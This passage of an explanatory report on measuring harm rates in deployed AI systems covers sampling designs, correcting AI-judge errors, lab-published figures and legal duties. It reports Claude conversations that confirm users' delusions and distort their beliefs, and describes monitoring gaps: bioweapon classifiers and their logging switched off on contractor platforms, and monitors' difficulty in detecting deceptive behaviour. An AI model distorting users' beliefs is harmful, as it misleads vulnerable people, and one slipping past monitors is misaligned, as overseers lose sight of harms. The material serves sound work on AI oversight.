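The company in the example uses 91% of its reviews to read every flagged conversation, so the flagged group adds no uncertainty to the estimated total. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the company should divide its reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes, a rule called Neyman allocation. The flagged group has 10,000 conversations and a standard deviation of 0.196, and the unflagged group has 990,000 conversations and a standard deviation of 0.045, so only about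 4% of the reviews should go to flagged conversations.

| Flagged conversations reviewed | Unflagged conversations reviewed | Standard error of the estimated 2,400 harms |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 990 | 1,413 |
| 464 | 10,526 | 443 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 447 |

The second row uses the same number of reviews as the first and cuts the error by more than two-thirds. But a flagged user may need help, so the company might have to read every flag anyway. In that case, it could reach nearly the same precision by adding about 9,000 random reviews (third row).

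A risk score allows finer choices than a yes-or-no flag. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the social platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item's chance of entering the daily sample is proportional to

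$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the item's number of views, $s_j$ is a risk score from a safety model, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the sample favours risky items. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives even the safest-looking item some chance of selection, which preserves positivity. The estimate then corrects for the selection probabilities.

With $\gamma = 1$, the share of violations in the samples was 6 to 11 times as high as in samples based on views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by a further 15%. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a rare violation with a low score then received a very large weight. When they made the risk score less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened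 by up to 63%. A poor risk score therefore reduces precision but does not bias the estimate, provided that the company records the selection probabilities.

Pinterest's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A company that tracked complaints alone could therefore miss real changes in what users see.

### When an AI judge does the reading

Companies increasingly ask a language model to do the reviewing, because it can read everything. For rare harms, its false alarms matter most. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, and the judge catches a share $r$ of harmful conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the rate it reports is

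$$\theta_{\text{judge}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the 990,000 unflagged conversations contain 2,000 harmful ones, and a judge with $r = 80\%$ and $f = 1\%$ reads them all. It will correctly label 1,600 conversations as harmful and wrongly label about 9,880 others as harmful, giving an estimated rate of 1.16% when the true rate is 0.20%.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after two epidemiologists who faced the same problem with medical tests:

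$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{judge}} - f}{r - f}.$$

This recovers 0.20%, but only if the company knows $f$ very accurately. If it estimates $f$ as 0.9%, the corrected rate is 0.33%, and if it estimates 1.1%, the rate is 0.08%. People would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations to measure $f$ to within 0.1 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends intervals that account for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the test data. Dobi and colleagues estimate those error rates from a random subsample of the same daily sample, and apply the correction once $f$ exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

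A correction that works for one model can fail for another. Suppose the old version of a chatbot has a harm rate of 2% and its replacement has 1.5%, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the old version's harmless answers and 2% of the new version's, perhaps because the new answers are longer. If the company corrects both harm rates using the judge's error rates on the old version, the new version's corrected rate is 2.7%, so the safer version looks more dangerous. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two AI judges graded two models' answers to exam questions, and each judge was scored by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Using one set of error rates for both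 models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before comparing them.

A safer use of the judge is to combine its ratings with a random sample of human ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the human rating as the quantity of interest and the AI rating as a predictor of it, which is the AIPW method from the section on reweighting, so the estimate stays valid even if the judge is poor. Kim's variance formula also shows how many human reviews the judge can save. To match the precision of $n^*$ human reviews with $N$ AI ratings, the company needs

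$$n = \frac{N}{1+\dfrac{N/n^*-1}{1-R^2}}$$

human reviews, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings explain. With $R^2 = 0.7$ and 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human reviews do the work of 200. More AI ratings help less and less, and the number needed never falls below $n^*(1-R^2)$, here 60.

For rare harms, the reduction in human reviews can be small. The judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate has an $R^2$ of only 0.11 on the unflagged conversations, because most of its alarms are false. By Kim's formula, it could reduce the number of human reviews from 990 to 881 at best.

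The same judge is more useful for deciding which conversations people read. If the company draws 166 of its 990 reviews at random from the conversations the judge marked as harmful and 824 at random from the rest, the standard error falls from 1,413 to about 755, which is equivalent to more than tripling the number of reviews. But the 824 reviews will probably contain no harm, and that result would still be compatible with the judge having missed up to about 4,400 harms. Only more random reviews of conversations the judge did not mark as harmful can lower that limit.

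### What the laboratories have published

AI labs published several kinds of figures from their own traffic in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of distress and reported tests of how the company's models respond. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains how OpenAI built some of those tests from difficult production cases. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Claude could distort users' beliefs, values or actions.

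| Figure | How researchers chose the cases | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Not stated | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| Replies that met OpenAI's standards on suicide and self-harm | Deliberately difficult cases | More than 1,000 test conversations | 91%, up from 77% |
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | Random sample, then an AI screener | 1,499,397 Claude conversations | 0.076% |

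The 0.15% that the incident-monitoring framework in the previous section used to estimate exposure is the share of ChatGPT users who may need a careful reply, not the share it harmed. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once. The rates per message are lower, at 0.05% for suicidal thoughts, 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.03% for attachment. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.15% of them would be 1.2 million people a week.

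OpenAI published no sampling method or confidence intervals for these estimates and warned that they could change materially as its methods improve. It also noted that even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.05% of messages truly contained signs of suicidal thoughts, a classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag 0.14% of all messages. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it corrected for such errors. The estimates are good evidence that very many people discuss these subjects with ChatGPT, but a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point could come from the classifier alone.

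OpenAI gave only relative changes for harm itself. It estimated that an update cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. The number of poor replies remains unknown, because a 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, which supports the claim of improvement. But they agreed with one another in only 71–77% of cases, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

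The test scores in the table can't supply the missing rate either. OpenAI built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and stated that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Such tests can show whether a known weakness is gone, but they can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models are equally reliable, each failing on 5% of all requests, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first fails every time and the second only 5% of the time. On OpenAI's mental health test, compliance rose from 27% to 92% between versions of GPT-5. To see how much of that gain carries over to ordinary conversations, OpenAI would also have to test both versions on a random sample of those conversations.

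Anthropic's study started from a random sample of a week's traffic in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, leaving 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of each. It rated 0.076% of the full sample, or about 1,140 conversations, as having severe potential for distorting reality. A conversation might get this rating if Claude had confirmed a user's delusions about a government plot. At the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such conversations.

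With so many conversations, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.072% to 0.080%. The judge's mistakes could add much more error. Sharma and colleagues validated it on 50 conversations, where its rating matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and came within one level of severity 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule out a 1% rate of false "severe" ratings, which would add about 1,100 false cases among the 110,233 and could account for almost the whole finding. Missed cases seem to cause less error. In a separate test on conversations that users had rated, the screener discarded about 12% of those that the full method would have rated moderate or severe for distortion. Sharma and colleagues caution that their study doesn't offer high-precision estimates.

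The numerator is also a count of potential rather than observed harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action they regretted or that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. They consider these likely lower bounds, because people who come to regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

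The study's evidence for a historical trend is weaker. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. But users choose which conversations to rate. Suppose they rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 20 are worrying and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.7% even though worrying conversations are no more common. Sharma and colleagues list this as one possible explanation for the rise.

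Ratings are also a poor way to choose which conversations to review. Conversations with potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a company that reviewed only thumbs-down conversations would tend to miss them.

### Traffic nobody monitored and counts without a baseline

A random sample represents only the traffic from which the company draws it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flagged traffic, so the monitoring system would have shown no incidents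 there, no matter how many occurred.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan every message people sent in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. The scan was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. It counted only the transcripts it flagged, so estimating how many high-risk transcripts it missed would also require reviewing a random sample of the unflagged ones.

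OpenAI disclosed that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company gave no denominator, such as the number of users or conversations, and no figure for earlier quarters. As with incident counts, a rise in referrals does not necessarily mean more threats. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the figures it will contain. The count would be much easier to interpret if OpenAI also published the number of conversations flagged and reviewed, and the share of a random sample of unflagged conversations that met the referral standard.

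### What to record and what to randomise

An operator has to make most of these provisions before collecting data:

| What to record or fix | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The propensity of each action, saved when the system acts | Analysts can't reweight the log to a different policy |
| The version of the model, instructions, filters and router | Results from several systems look like results from one |
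| Refusals and hand-offs, with later outcomes where possible | Harm per answer looks like harm per request |
| Each case's probability of human review | Reviewed cases can't stand for the others |
| The AI judge's version, and its errors on a random sample | A change in the judge looks like a change in harm |
| Definitions, waiting periods and reporting dates | Someone can stop or redefine the count at a favourable moment |

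Pinterest's system stores the sampled items, their weights and their labels, along with the versions of the model, instructions and policy that produced each label. When the company updates its risk score, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that the estimates agree. It also periodically relabels old samples after a policy change so that past and present rates use the same definition. A team that needs estimates before its fixed reporting dates can use confidence sequences.

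For agents, an operator should also log every request for permission, along with the restrictions discussed in the previous section, in a place the agent can't alter. The operator also has to choose between sampling runs and sampling steps. If 900 runs have 10 steps each and 100 have 200 each, the long runs make up only 10% of runs but contain 69% of the steps. A random sample of steps therefore estimates harm per step, so an operator who wants to estimate harm per run should draw whole runs at random.

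### Choosing how to randomise actions

Random review helps to estimate the harm of what the system already does. Estimating the harm of a different policy also requires some variation in the system's actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* works out which propensities give the most precise inverse propensity weighted estimate, depending on what the operator knows beforehand:

- If the operator knows neither the target policy nor how outcomes differ between actions, choosing actions uniformly at random gives the smallest worst-case error.
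- If it knows only the target policy, it should run that policy.
- If it knows both, it should choose each action with probability proportional to $\pi_t(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}$, where $\pi_t$ is the target policy and $\mu(a,x)$ is the probability that action $a$ produces the outcome in situation $x$.

In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations from a well-designed logging policy were as informative as 100,000 from uniform choice. In practice, operators only have estimates of $\mu$. The paper shows that using noisy estimates directly makes the result less precise, and recommends pulling them towards their average first.

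The outcomes in the paper are desirable, such as a user playing a recommended song. The paper proves that the third design produces at least as many of these outcomes as the target policy would, so users benefit while the company learns. When the outcome is harm, the same theorem implies that the most informative design causes at least as much harm as the target policy would.

Suppose an assistant currently uses a cautious style of answer that causes harm 1% of the time. The operator is considering a policy that would use a bolder style, with a harm rate of 4%, for half of its answers. To estimate that policy's harm rate with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, it could log data in several ways:

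| Share of answers in the bolder style | Answers needed | Extra harms compared with using only the cautious style |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (most precise design) | 3,500 | 70 |
| 50% (the target policy itself) | 3,900 | 59 |
| 20% | 8,400 | 50 |

Using the bolder style less often causes fewer extra harms but makes the estimate take longer. The number of extra harms cannot fall below 48, however rarely the style is used, because the estimate still needs about 1,600 bolder answers. Better predictions of which answers will cause harm could reduce the number of answers needed, but rare harms are hard to predict.

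Reviewing conversations at random exposes users to no new harm from the assistant, though it does reduce their privacy. Anthropic's study limited that loss by having models rate the conversations and write summaries without identifying details. Randomising actions, however, means that some users receive a riskier answer so that the operator can learn from it. Medical researchers generally accept randomisation only when they are uncertain which treatment is better, and a similar limit makes sense here. An operator could reasonably randomise between two wordings of a safe reply, but it should not randomly answer requests for suicide methods to find out how often the answers lead to a death.

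An operator can learn about risky actions without taking them in several ways. It can generate the answer that the system withheld and have experts grade it without showing it to the user. It can run agents in closed test environments with fake accounts and files. If handing a request to a qualified person is at least as safe for the user, it can also randomise towards caution, for example by handing over a random 5% of the requests the system would normally answer. Comparing outcomes then shows whether the system's usual answers cause more harm than a hand-off would. None of these methods shows what users would do after receiving an answer that the system currently refuses to give. The operator can only put bounds on the rate of harm from such answers or accept that it is unknown.

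### Official guidance and legal duties

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems like these, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with government, industry and academic experts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as NIST AI 800-4. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

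Several of the gaps that Rao and colleagues list can bias estimates of harm rates. Companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents, so outsiders lack the denominators needed to calculate rates. Logs are scattered across a system's components, so a refusal by one may be hard to connect with an answer from another. Monitors struggle to detect drift, capture how people and AI systems influence each other, and identify deceptive behaviour. Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor and how to balance automated checks with human ones. The allocation formulas above answer part of the second question, once an operator has decided which rate to estimate and how precisely. NIST AI 800-4 describes the field's problems and imposes no duties on companies.

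Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies with the law. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, and Article 12 requires the systems to be able to log events automatically. Most ordinary chatbot use falls outside the high-risk category, but providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must also track and report serious incidents under Article 55.

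These articles don't require a random review sample, a denominator or a correction for selection. A provider could therefore report every serious incident it knows about and still be unable to state a harm rate. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should collect data on how people use AI systems as well as on incidents, and link the two. That would give regulators a denominator, but they would still need random reviews to estimate how many harms go unreported.
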